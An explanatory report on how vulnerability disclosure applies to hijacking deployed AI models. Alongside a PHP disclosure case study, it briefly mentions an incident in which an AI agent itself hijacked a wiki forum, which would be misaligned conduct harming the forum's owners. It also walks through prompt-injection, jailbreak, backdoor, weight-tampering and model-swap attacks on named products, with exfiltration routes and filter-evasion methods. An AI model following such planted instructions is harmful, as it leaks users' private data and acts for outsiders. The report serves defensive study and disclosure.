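# Reporting and fixing vulnerabilities that let attackers hijack deployed AI models

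## How does vulnerability disclosure work, and what is there to attack in a deployed AI model?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of a product, and later the public, about a security flaw in it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The software industry has about thirty years of practice in handling such flaws. It now has to decide how much of that practice applies to AI models, because people keep finding ways to *hijack* deployed models, which means making them act for an outsider, against those who run or use them.

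In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the usual procedure for software, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, who gets time to fix it before the details are published. The agreed period of secrecy, called the *embargo*, is meant to keep attackers from learning about a flaw before others can protect themselves against it.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides vulnerability disclosure among five roles. The *finder* discovers the flaw, and the *reporter*, often the same person, notifies the *vendor*, who makes or maintains the product. The *deployer* runs the product and has to install the fix. A *coordinator* acts as go-between when a vendor does not answer, when the reporter and vendor are in dispute, or when one flaw affects many vendors. Coordinators include CERT/CC itself, national response teams and, by BSA's definition, recognised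 bug bounty providers.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Both can allow *remote code execution* without a login, meaning that an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes how each works. In one, PHP runs out of memory while setting up the data for a web request, and the clean-up code then treats the half-built data as valid. In the other, data from one request outlives the memory that held it, and a later request picks it up.

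According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a Japanese trade press article, a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation first noticed the out-of-memory problem in 2024 while fixing faults found by an outside audit. Nobody had yet found a way to attack it, so clearer problems took priority. Some of the possible fixes also threatened to break existing programs, and others required changes to outside extensions. The security team wanted agreement among the developers but did not get it, and the work stalled.

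The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers reported remote code execution from the same root cause, and OpenAI independently pointed to that cause the same day. CERT/CC warns finders that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too.

The next step was *triage*, in which the vendor checks that a report is real and ranks it against other work. The vendor immediately gave the August report top priority. AI tools helped to verify reports and reproduce the attack, while people judged the reports and chose the fix. During the embargo, the security company Wiz reported another attack route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. Since July the vendor's team has published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, @IT reported.

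The PHP team gave the patches to Linux distributions and some other suppliers early so that updated packages would be ready on release day. Each extra party makes a leak more likely, though, and this embargo was broken several times. The team had planned the release for 22 October. *PHP2Shell*, a timeline from the web-filtering company Fastly, dates the first leak to about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when the flaws' identifiers began to circulate on forums without technical details. The team brought the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its attack working, by mistake. The next morning Chainguard, a supplier with early access, released software containing the fix more than six hours before it was available to everyone else, which gave attackers a chance to study what had changed.

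By then, outsiders were already probing for the flaw. Fastly recorded the first tool named after the bug ten hours before the release. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon caught an attempt to exploit the flaw on a decoy server as early as 17 October, and that it remains unclear how that attacker knew of it.

The fixed versions and the public advisory came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. The team also wrote minimal patches for three old, unsupported versions. For those who could not update at once, the advisory listed settings that reduce exposure, with a warning that only the update is a complete solution. Deployers still had to act, and in mid-November more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched, according to a count by the scanning company Censys reported in Cybernews'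 *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

Simpler cases move much faster. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) describes reporting a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages, to Meta on 29 November 2025. The patch and the announcement followed on 3 December, and a working attack was circulating publicly about 30 hours later.

### Identifiers and severity scores

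Each of these flaws has a *CVE*, a public identifier for one specific software vulnerability. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how MITRE, an American non-profit, manages the system, settles disputes and authorises other organisations to issue CVEs within their own field. The Apache Software Foundation, for instance, handles flaws in Apache projects. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database also names the affected products in a standard form, classifies the underlying weakness and gives a severity score.

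Each flaw should get only one CVE number, so duplicates sometimes have to be rejected. The makers of Next.js, a framework built on React, obtained a second CVE for Davidson's finding. Rapid7 (2025) noted that the second number was later rejected as a duplicate because the root cause was the same.

A vendor reserves a number once it has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw, and the entry becomes public later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the days between reservation and publication to measure how long a vendor knows about a flaw before the public does. This is a lower bound, since discovery comes before reservation. In the PHP case, it would miss the two years when the problem had no confirmed attack.

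It took eighteen and a half years, until April 2018, to reach the first 100,000 CVEs, but 2026 alone passed 100,000 in 322 days, according to researcher Jerry Gamblin's count in The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026).

The severity score, the *CVSS*, runs from 0 to 10. The React flaw scored 10.0 and the two PHP flaws 9.2 each. Severity and ease of attack help a vendor decide how fast to respond. Soon after PHP2Shell, the PHP team learned of a related flaw that an attacker could use only under an unusual combination of settings. The team published a precaution and left the fix for the next regular release.

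### Where the practice came from

The *CERT Guide to CVD* dates CERT/CC's coordination work to the centre's founding in 1988. For much of the following decade, vendors and security researchers disagreed about when to make flaws public. Many vendors wanted flaws kept secret until they had a fix, with no deadline for producing one. Advocates of *full disclosure* argued that vendors would never fix flaws without pressure, and they posted complete details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. The posts helped users protect themselves but were also available to attackers.

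A fixed deadline is the compromise between the two camps. The vendor gets time to fix the flaw, and the finder can publish when that time runs out. The best-known deadline is the 90 days allowed by Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters. It caused friction early on, when the team published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed the date. In 2015 the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. By 2020 the team said that vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported in time, according to Security Magazine. Vendors are probably less likely to meet a deadline set by a lone researcher without Google's backing.

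Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. Since 2021, the team has waited another 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. If a vendor patches on day 47, for example, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90 and no grace period, the team publishes anyway. Vendors get seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already using the flaw.

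The extra 30 days did not solve an earlier delay. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explained that one company may have a fix ready while the companies that build on its code have not yet passed it to their customers. Project Zero has therefore published a running list since July 2025 of which vendor has received a report, about which product, and when. In early November 2026, the entries on this *Reporting Transparency* page still had 90-day deadlines, even though AI is shortening the time an attacker needs.

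Two other customs developed alongside the deadline. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Netscape offered one for its browser in 1995. *Safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. It matters because probing someone else's system can legally resemble breaking into it.

### The layers of a deployed model

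In the PHP case, everyone knew what the product was and who maintained it, but both take more explaining with an AI model. For example, a firm might give its staff an email assistant built on a model it rents from a developer. An employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's messages and draft some replies.

The request goes first to the *harness*, the ordinary software that runs the assistant. The harness assembles one long text: the firm's standing instructions, the employee's request, notes saved from earlier sessions, and the emails themselves. It sends that text to the developer's servers, where serving software uses the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set during training, to calculate a reply one fragment of a word at a time. The reply may be plain text or a request to use a tool, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. If it is a tool request, the harness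 carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. A model that uses tools in this way over many steps is an *agent*.

*Safeguards* sit at several points along the route. Some are in the weights, which are trained to make the model refuse certain requests. Others are separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, monitors that watch the agent's actions, or a rule that a person must approve each outgoing message.

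| Layer | Who controls it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model | The developer, by retraining or replacing the model; anyone with a downloaded copy, for that copy only |
| Serving hardware and software | The developer or a cloud company | Those operators, and the maintainers of the code libraries underneath |
| System instructions | The firm that builds the product, sometimes with additions from the developer | The same parties, within minutes |
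| Text the model reads | Nobody in particular | Users, and any stranger who can send an email or edit a web page |
| Memory | Whoever runs the harness | The model, as it saves notes; users, where the product lets them |
| Tools | The firm that connects them and sets their permissions | The firm, and the outside companies that supply the tools |
| Harness | The firm, or the supplier of a ready-made agent | Its programmers, through an ordinary update |
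| Safeguards | The developer for training and most filters, the firm for permissions and approvals | Each party, for its own part |

Much of this is conventional software with conventional flaws. Cattell and colleagues list CVEs in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, three code libraries that many AI systems use. Anyone who finds such a flaw can report it just as Calif reported the one in PHP. They also cite a 2023 CVE in which manipulating a language model led to remote code execution. The flaw was in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications around models, which ran code that the model had written.

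The text that the model reads has no close counterpart in the PHP case. Outsiders routinely write some of this text, so an attacker can plant instructions in an email or a web page that the model then follows as if they were legitimate. This is called *prompt injection*. A *jailbreak* is a technique that the user, rather than an outsider, applies to get the model to do what its developer forbids.

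Even naming the affected product can be hard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families and versions, with different modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need all these details to fix a problem, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The reporter may not know the rest. Cattell and colleagues observe that most consumer models run as closed services that do not make the version apparent, and that nobody outside can reproduce the original fault once the developer has changed something.

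### Assumptions that AI strains

The procedure used to report and patch the PHP flaws rests on three assumptions that may not fit machine-learning models. The first is that a given version of a program either has the flaw or does not, but Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. The second is that a flaw belongs to one product, with one vendor to notify, but Longpre and colleagues describe "universal" flaws that can affect many developers' systems at once. The third is that a patch will remove the flaw, but fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

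## What is a hijack, and how does it differ from a jailbreak and a prompt injection?

Whether a company accepts a vulnerability report can depend on what the finder calls the attack. In June 2026 the security firm Adversa AI reported a new attack technique to xAI, which makes the Grok models. The technique also worked on Google's Gemini, but according to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, the firm could not disclose it to Google because Google's vulnerability reporting programme excludes jailbreaks.

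"Jailbreak" describes an aim (breaking the developer's rules), "prompt injection" describes a technique (passing text off as an instruction), and "hijack" describes a result (a model that acts for an outsider), so one incident can be all three. Planting text for an agent to read is the best-known way to hijack it, but an attacker can also alter the model's weights, replace the model or take over access to it.

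### Jailbreaks

In a typical jailbreak, someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, the model refuses, and the person tries other wordings to get around the refusal. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out that it is often unclear who the victim is. The user gets what they asked for, and any harm comes later, to people outside the conversation.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, defines a jailbreak as an attack on a model's training that aims to produce content the training taught the model to refuse. A jailbreak therefore needs no other instructions to override. The survey's example is the "grandma" exploit, a well-known role-play trick, sent to a model with no standing instructions from any firm.

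The developer makes most of the repairs, by retraining the model or adding filters. Anyone running a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safety training, so they have little need for a jailbreak.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection requires existing instructions for the attacker to override. In the earlier example of the email assistant, a stranger might email the employee an instruction to forward certain files. The injection works if the model treats the stranger's instruction as a command.

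The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) traces this to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Conventional software can often enforce such a boundary. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that nothing enforces it in a language model, which resolves conflicts between instructions through habits learned in training. Developers can train the model to give priority to the right source, and they can mark which text is data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that such measures add the distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it. It prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a system with real powers that an attacker can trick it into misusing.

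Models now differ widely in how well they resist malicious instructions hidden in content they process. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a public tracker of its own tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks of this kind, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

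The email example is an *indirect* prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the model through material it reads on someone else's behalf. In a *direct* prompt injection, the user types the overriding instruction. This closely resembles a jailbreak, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate the two.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from direct prompt injections by whether the agent may ever pursue the objective of the user's prompt. A jailbreak has an objective that the agent should refuse in every context. The paper's example is a researcher who asks a biology agent how to weaponise anthrax. In a direct prompt injection, the objective is allowed in some contexts but conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. For instance, an agent may be forbidden to reveal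 the firm's pricing algorithm to customers but allowed to disclose it in an internal audit. An agent that resists every jailbreak can still reveal the algorithm to a customer, because its safety training gives it no reason to refuse.

*SoK* gives further examples of injections that break only the application's rules, such as getting a support bot to recommend a competitor or a translation tool to write code, neither of which is dangerous in itself.

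*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) observes that in direct injections and jailbreaks, the command comes from an authenticated user, someone entitled to give the agent commands, whereas in an indirect injection it comes from someone with no such right. Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the American and British government testing institutes, stress that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so the victim may never find out. An agent can carry out the planted instruction and still return a normal-looking summary of the user's emails.

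### Hijacks

CAISI's tests show how prompt injection can lead to a hijack. They use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, in which an agent working on a legitimate task encounters planted instructions. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, the testers count it as hijacked. CAISI added a scenario in which the agent has a command line and the planted text tells it to download and run an untrusted program, which it often did. For the computer's owner, the result is remote code execution, as with the PHP flaws, even though the attacker only wrote text.

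The table compares the terms as the rest of this text uses them.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the term describes | An aim | A technique | A result |
| Who attacks | The user | Usually an outsider who plants text; in the direct form, the user | An outsider, by any route |
| Who suffers | Often nobody in the conversation; perhaps other people later | The user, or the firm that runs the product | The people who run or use the model, or whose data it holds |
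| What changes | The model's response to a forbidden request | The text that the model reads, and through it the task | The text, the memory, the weights, the whole model, or only who controls it |
| Who can fix it | Mainly the developer, through training and filters | The developer in part; the firm, by limiting what the agent can reach | Whoever controls the layer that the attacker used |

The bottom right cell matters most for disclosure, because a finder who knows only that an agent has been acting for an outsider does not yet know whom to report it to.

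### Unsettled usage

Some sources use these terms differently. CAISI defines "agent hijacking" as a type of indirect prompt injection, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026), an academic survey, treats hijacking as an application of indirect injection. But *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists "goal hijacking" under direct injection.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, comes closer to defining a hijack by its result. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* shows "Agent Goal Hijack" as a separate category in OWASP's list for agents. In Adversa AI's reading, an attacker can hijack an agent's goals through malicious instructions in content, messages from other agents, or tampering with the agent's configuration. OWASP's separate list for language model applications is less helpful on jailbreaks, because the 2025 version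 treats them as a form of prompt injection, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*

Security companies also use "hijacking" where nobody has changed the model's behaviour. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* applies it to stolen computing power. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, uses it for an incident in which the AI agent did the hijacking, which OpenAI called a "misalignment". Readers of a report on "AI hijacking" have to check which of these the reporter means.

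### New attacks that fit the old terms badly

Some finders now argue that their attacks need a separate category. *Beware EviLLM*, published in October 2026, concerns attacks that make a coding model write exploitable flaws into its users' programs. The paper distinguishes these attacks from jailbreaks by their threat model, meaning the assumptions about who attacks whom. The output alone does not distinguish them, since jailbreakers have also made models write vulnerable code. A jailbreaker is the end user, whereas here a third party wants to harm the end user and everyone who later runs the code. If the model introduces a weakness in how a program queries its database, the attacker may gain access to the data of all that program's users. This is a hijack by the definition in the table, and the victim might not notice it until long after the conversation.

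*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) compares its attack with "prompt-based agent hijacking". A *skill* is a package of instructions that users add to an agent to customise it. Developers have been training models to ignore instructions that turn up in data, which makes it harder to hijack an agent through an email. A skill, however, counts as a legitimate instruction because the user added it. The attack spreads the unwanted behaviour over several skills that hand work to one another. The paper also cites CompoSkill, related research that looks for dangerous combinations of skills that each pass a security scanner. The attack is a borderline case because it still consists of text, but it doesn't meet the usual test for an indirect injection, since the user has authorised the source.

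Much research on agents considers only attacks made through text. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), for instance, assumes that the attacker cannot modify the model's parameters or the harness. That is a reasonable way to limit an experiment, but a real attacker might be able to modify either one.

### Altering the weights in memory

Eclypsium, a hardware security firm in Portland, Oregon, published a demonstration on 29 October 2026 of an attack that changes the model itself without changing the conversation. A CNN report carried by Scripps News describes two of the results. In one, the tampering greatly increased a model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a user who asked about chest pain got advice from the altered model to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

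A running model's weights are stored in a server's memory. Large data centres often add a *data processing unit*, or DPU, a small computer that takes over networking and security work from the server's main processor. Some DPUs can read and write the server's memory directly. An attacker who controls one of these can overwrite some of the weights, and the model then calculates its answers from the altered weights. Eclypsium said that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user sees no sign of it. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the company's own account, adds that traditional security controls can fail to detect the compromise.

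The attack requires considerable access. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach either the DPU or the *baseboard management controller*, a small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely. The operator must also have left certain security settings disabled. Eclypsium considers states such as China, Russia and the US capable of such an attack on a chosen target.

Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, worked with the firm on the research. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. The spokesperson said strong protections on memory access can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

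Both positions seem fair. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them and called the attacks fundamentally the same as any others that use direct memory access. The new part is what the attacker does with that access. Other work also makes the first steps look plausible. In the 2026 conference talk *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, the Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated a way past the start-up protections of Nvidia's BlueField 3 DPU and an attack from the DPU on the host's memory. The security researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in management controllers in the summer of 2026. In the slides for *LightsOut*, a DEF CON talk on those flaws, Moore rated at least 12% of the controllers sampled inside private networks as trivial to exploit.

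Altering a model's weights does not always amount to a hijack, as an earlier hardware attack shows. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes how, in 2025, researchers flipped a single bit in an Nvidia graphics chip's memory and caused a massive loss of accuracy in the model running on it. The attacker could be another customer sharing the same chip in the cloud. This attack was sabotage, whereas Eclypsium steered the model's answers towards particular conclusions, which is much closer to taking control.

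The disclosure went to unusual recipients for an attack on an AI model. Eclypsium worked with the chip company and briefed two US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Retraining a tampered model would do little about the flaw, because an attacker could overwrite the new weights too.

### Swapping the model

An easier method is to replace the model before anyone starts it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers could do this by taking over abandoned names on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

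Each model there has a two-part name, made up of its publisher's account name and its title, and many programs fetch the model by that name alone. When a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old title. Programs that still used the original name would then download the replacement.

Between the deletion and the takeover, users' programs would fail to find the model, which might alert the users. If the publisher had first transferred the model to another account, the programs kept working, because Hugging Face redirected requests from the old name to the new one. Once an attacker registered the old account name, the attacker's upload took precedence over the redirect. Company acquisitions could easily produce this situation, since the buyer moves the models and closes the old account.

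Unit 42 tested the idea on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose publishers had left Hugging Face. For each service, the researchers registered the name of one of these publishers and uploaded a model package with hidden code under it. When they deployed the packages, the code connected back to their servers. On Google's service, this gave them access to a container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model, which gave them a foothold in a customer's cloud environment. They then removed the hidden code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

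In these demonstrations, the damage came from code packaged with the model, so they were conventional remote code execution. An attacker could use the same route to supply a model that runs normally but gives subtly corrupted answers. Unit 42 gives the fictional example of a dental model that starts to misdiagnose.

Google, which received the report in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects Google's customers, but Unit 42 warned that the core problem remains for anyone who loads a model by name alone. It advises developers to tie their programs to one exact version of a model, or to keep a checked copy in storage they control.

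A trusted name also reveals little about what happened to the weights before the upload. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a *backdoor* in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. When the altered model ran inside OpenAI's Codex command-line tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The trigger may be text, but it doesn't have to contain an instruction, because the response is already in the weights.

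Ordinary testing would probably miss such a change. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore recommend cryptographic signatures, in joint guidance that Help Net Security summarises. A signature lets a firm confirm that the file it received matches the one the developer published. It would have exposed a swapped model if the firm had checked it against the right developer. It would not catch Eclypsium's attack, which alters the weights after the file has loaded.

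### Running on someone else's model

In *LLMjacking*, attackers steal access to a model without changing it. They look for servers left open to the internet, or for stolen *API keys*, the secret codes that customers' programs use to identify themselves to a model provider. The owner of the server or key then pays for the computing. The attackers stay anonymous, and if the provider bans an account for abuse, it bans the victim's.

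The security company Symantec studied hijacks with a honeypot, a decoy that poses as an unprotected AI service on the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the decoy had received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses by the time Symantec published its report on 21 October 2026. That figure measures interest more than successful hijacks. Most requests were scans for models, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed configuration files (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

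In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent sent the decoy the agent's complete working instructions, apparently because they mistook the decoy for a live model. The agent had no model of its own, so it used whichever exposed model it could find to plan its attacks, while its own modules did the scanning and break-ins. The instructions defined about 74 tools for tasks such as stealing databases and controlling networks of infected machines, and they allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators also wanted the agent to install cryptocurrency-mining software on the machines it infected. A day later, a second request from a different address contained a script for such software.

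The honeypot recorded the requests without running any of the tools, so Symantec could describe the agent's design in detail but could not tell how often it succeeds. The researchers found no new techniques in the agent, but they were concerned that the combination lets a less skilled person run a broad campaign by giving a model a goal.

The captured instructions also contained a jailbreak, which presented the theft of credentials as routine development work. The operators had stolen access to a model, but they still needed the jailbreak because many commercial models would otherwise refuse. The intended victims of the break-ins had no connection with the model's owner.

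Other honeypots suggest that this was not an isolated case. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that one campaign made money from stolen access to exposed AI systems, and that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 of its attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes someone connecting a kit of 150 offensive security tools to an exposed model server on 19 March 2026.

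### Hard cases

The definitions become harder to apply when a user attacks someone else. Suppose a customer of an online shop talks its support agent into revealing a stranger's address. Many people would call this a jailbreak, because the customer got round a rule. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* would probably class it as a direct prompt injection, because the agent is allowed to give the address to the person it belongs to. It is also a hijack because of its result. The customer is a legitimate user of the agent but has no right to see the stranger's data, and the agent acted against both the stranger and the shop. If the same customer had persuaded the agent to write something offensive for their own amusement, that would have been only a jailbreak.

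The label affects which fix people choose. A developer who treats the address case as a jailbreak may try to train the model to refuse more firmly. The shop can fix the problem more reliably by changing the harness so that the agent can look up only the logged-in customer's orders.

An assistant may read a planted email in March, save a note based on it, and act on the note in April during an unrelated task. Sources classify this attack differently. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* calls it memory contamination and separates it from indirect injection, where the agent meets the attacker's text during the current task. OWASP's list for agents also gives it a separate category, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that OWASP's newest list for language model applications has widened prompt injection to include persistence in memory. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) instead classifies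 each injection along nine dimensions, including whether the attacker intends to modify the agent itself.

Under the definitions used here, the prompt injection happens in March and the hijack in April. Deleting the email or blocking its sender in April would not help, because the note would still be in the agent's memory. Whoever repairs the agent has to clear the memory and close the route the injected text came through. A finder who notices only the April action may struggle to reproduce it, since a fresh copy of the agent lacks the note and behaves normally.

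The last case is a stolen API key for a model that behaves normally. The model works for an outsider at the key owner's expense, so this just about fits the definition of a hijack. But the model has no flaw. It answers the thief as it would answer the owner, whose own conversations are unaffected. The harm is greater if the key gives access to an agent connected to the owner's mailbox or files, because the thief can then tell the agent to read them. In either case, the owner needs to be told first, and the fix starts with cancelling the key.

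## How is a reported hijack fixed, and how can anyone tell that the fix works?

The owner of a stolen API key can cancel it and check at once that it no longer works. Other hijacks are harder to fix. The developer may be able to intervene in several places, and outsiders usually cannot see which one it chose. A model's responses also vary between attempts, so an attack that fails today may succeed tomorrow even if nothing has changed.

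### A chain that OpenAI broke in one day

In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new software vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

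CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this view to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) The testers then combined the flaws with an agent hijack to bypass the AI-based protections. The combined attack worked in about 50% of attempts. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

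The testers reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Both the success rate and the repair time come from OpenAI. NIST, which houses CAISI, confirmed the collaboration in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) but referred readers to the companies for details. OpenAI did not say which part of the chain it had repaired, or how often the attack worked afterwards.

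A chain fails if any necessary link fails, which may help explain the speed. Suppose the two software flaws work every time and the hijack works half the time. Repairing either software flaw stops the chain. If retraining the model instead made the hijack work half as often, the chain would still work in 25% of attempts. The software repair is clearly the better choice for the first day, but it leaves the agent as easy to hijack as before. Anyone who later finds a replacement for the repaired flaw can use the same hijack again.

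### SearchLeak and its relatives

Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search is an assistant that searches a company's emails, calendars and files. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describes an attack that required the victim to click just once, on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions and searched the victim's mailbox. It then wrote a reply that caused the victim's browser to send a request containing some of the stolen data.

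Two protections should have prevented this. One turned any active content in Copilot's reply into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already sent the request. The other limited which sites the page could contact. Microsoft's search engine Bing was on the approved list, and one of Bing's functions would contact an outside server on request, so the data left through Bing. Varonis points out that the attack needed all three weaknesses, two of which are types that web developers have known about for years.

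Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers. Its 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and describes it as fully mitigated, with no action needed from customers. Varonis published its account on 15 June. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

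A repair of this kind reaches every customer at once, whereas more than half of the exposed servers in the PHP case were still unpatched weeks after the release. But anyone could read PHP's patch and test the new version against the old one, and Copilot's customers can do neither. Microsoft's advisory classifies the flaw as command injection, which fits the first of the three weaknesses, but it doesn't describe the change, so customers cannot tell whether Microsoft repaired all three or only one.

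This matters because the first weakness has turned up repeatedly. Varonis had already used a link to give instructions to Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of it in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised to find that the technique also worked on the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger protections. A third attack, CoSnitch, again made Copilot Personal run instructions from a link. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) dates Varonis's report to December 2025 and Microsoft's fix to 18 August 2026. Microsoft therefore had the CoSnitch report when it patched Reprompt, but took about seven more months to fix CoSnitch.

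### An attack on Grok that still worked at publication

In *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), Adversa AI describes how it used encryption to get instructions past Grok's safeguards. The attacker publishes a web page containing encrypted text and the means to decrypt it, and a user asks Grok to summarise the page. Filters that check incoming text cannot read the instructions because they classify text without running programs. Grok then decrypts the text by running a program in an isolated environment called a *sandbox*. The instructions reach the model as the output of its own program, which it treats as more trustworthy than text from a stranger's web page.

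In the demonstration, the instructions made Grok collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation. Grok then opened a web address that carried this information to the attacker. It didn't ask the user for confirmation or show a warning.

Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through the company's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no answer. The attack still worked on 19 August, and the next day Adversa AI published its account without the working text. xAI does not appear to have announced a fix since.

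In June, Adversa AI used the same technique to jailbreak Google's Gemini and obtain forbidden content. By August the technique succeeded much less often, although the firm had not been able to report it to Google. Adversa AI could not say whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. Google may have fixed the problem deliberately, or an unrelated update may have made the attack less reliable. In the second case, another update could make it more reliable again.

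### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI's repair of a flaw called ShadowLeak shows how a fix can stop the reported attack but miss a close variant. The flaw was in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web or a user's inbox and writes a detailed report on what it finds. Three researchers at the security company Radware discovered it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. An attacker only had to send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the agent read the inbox, it followed the instructions and sent out private data.

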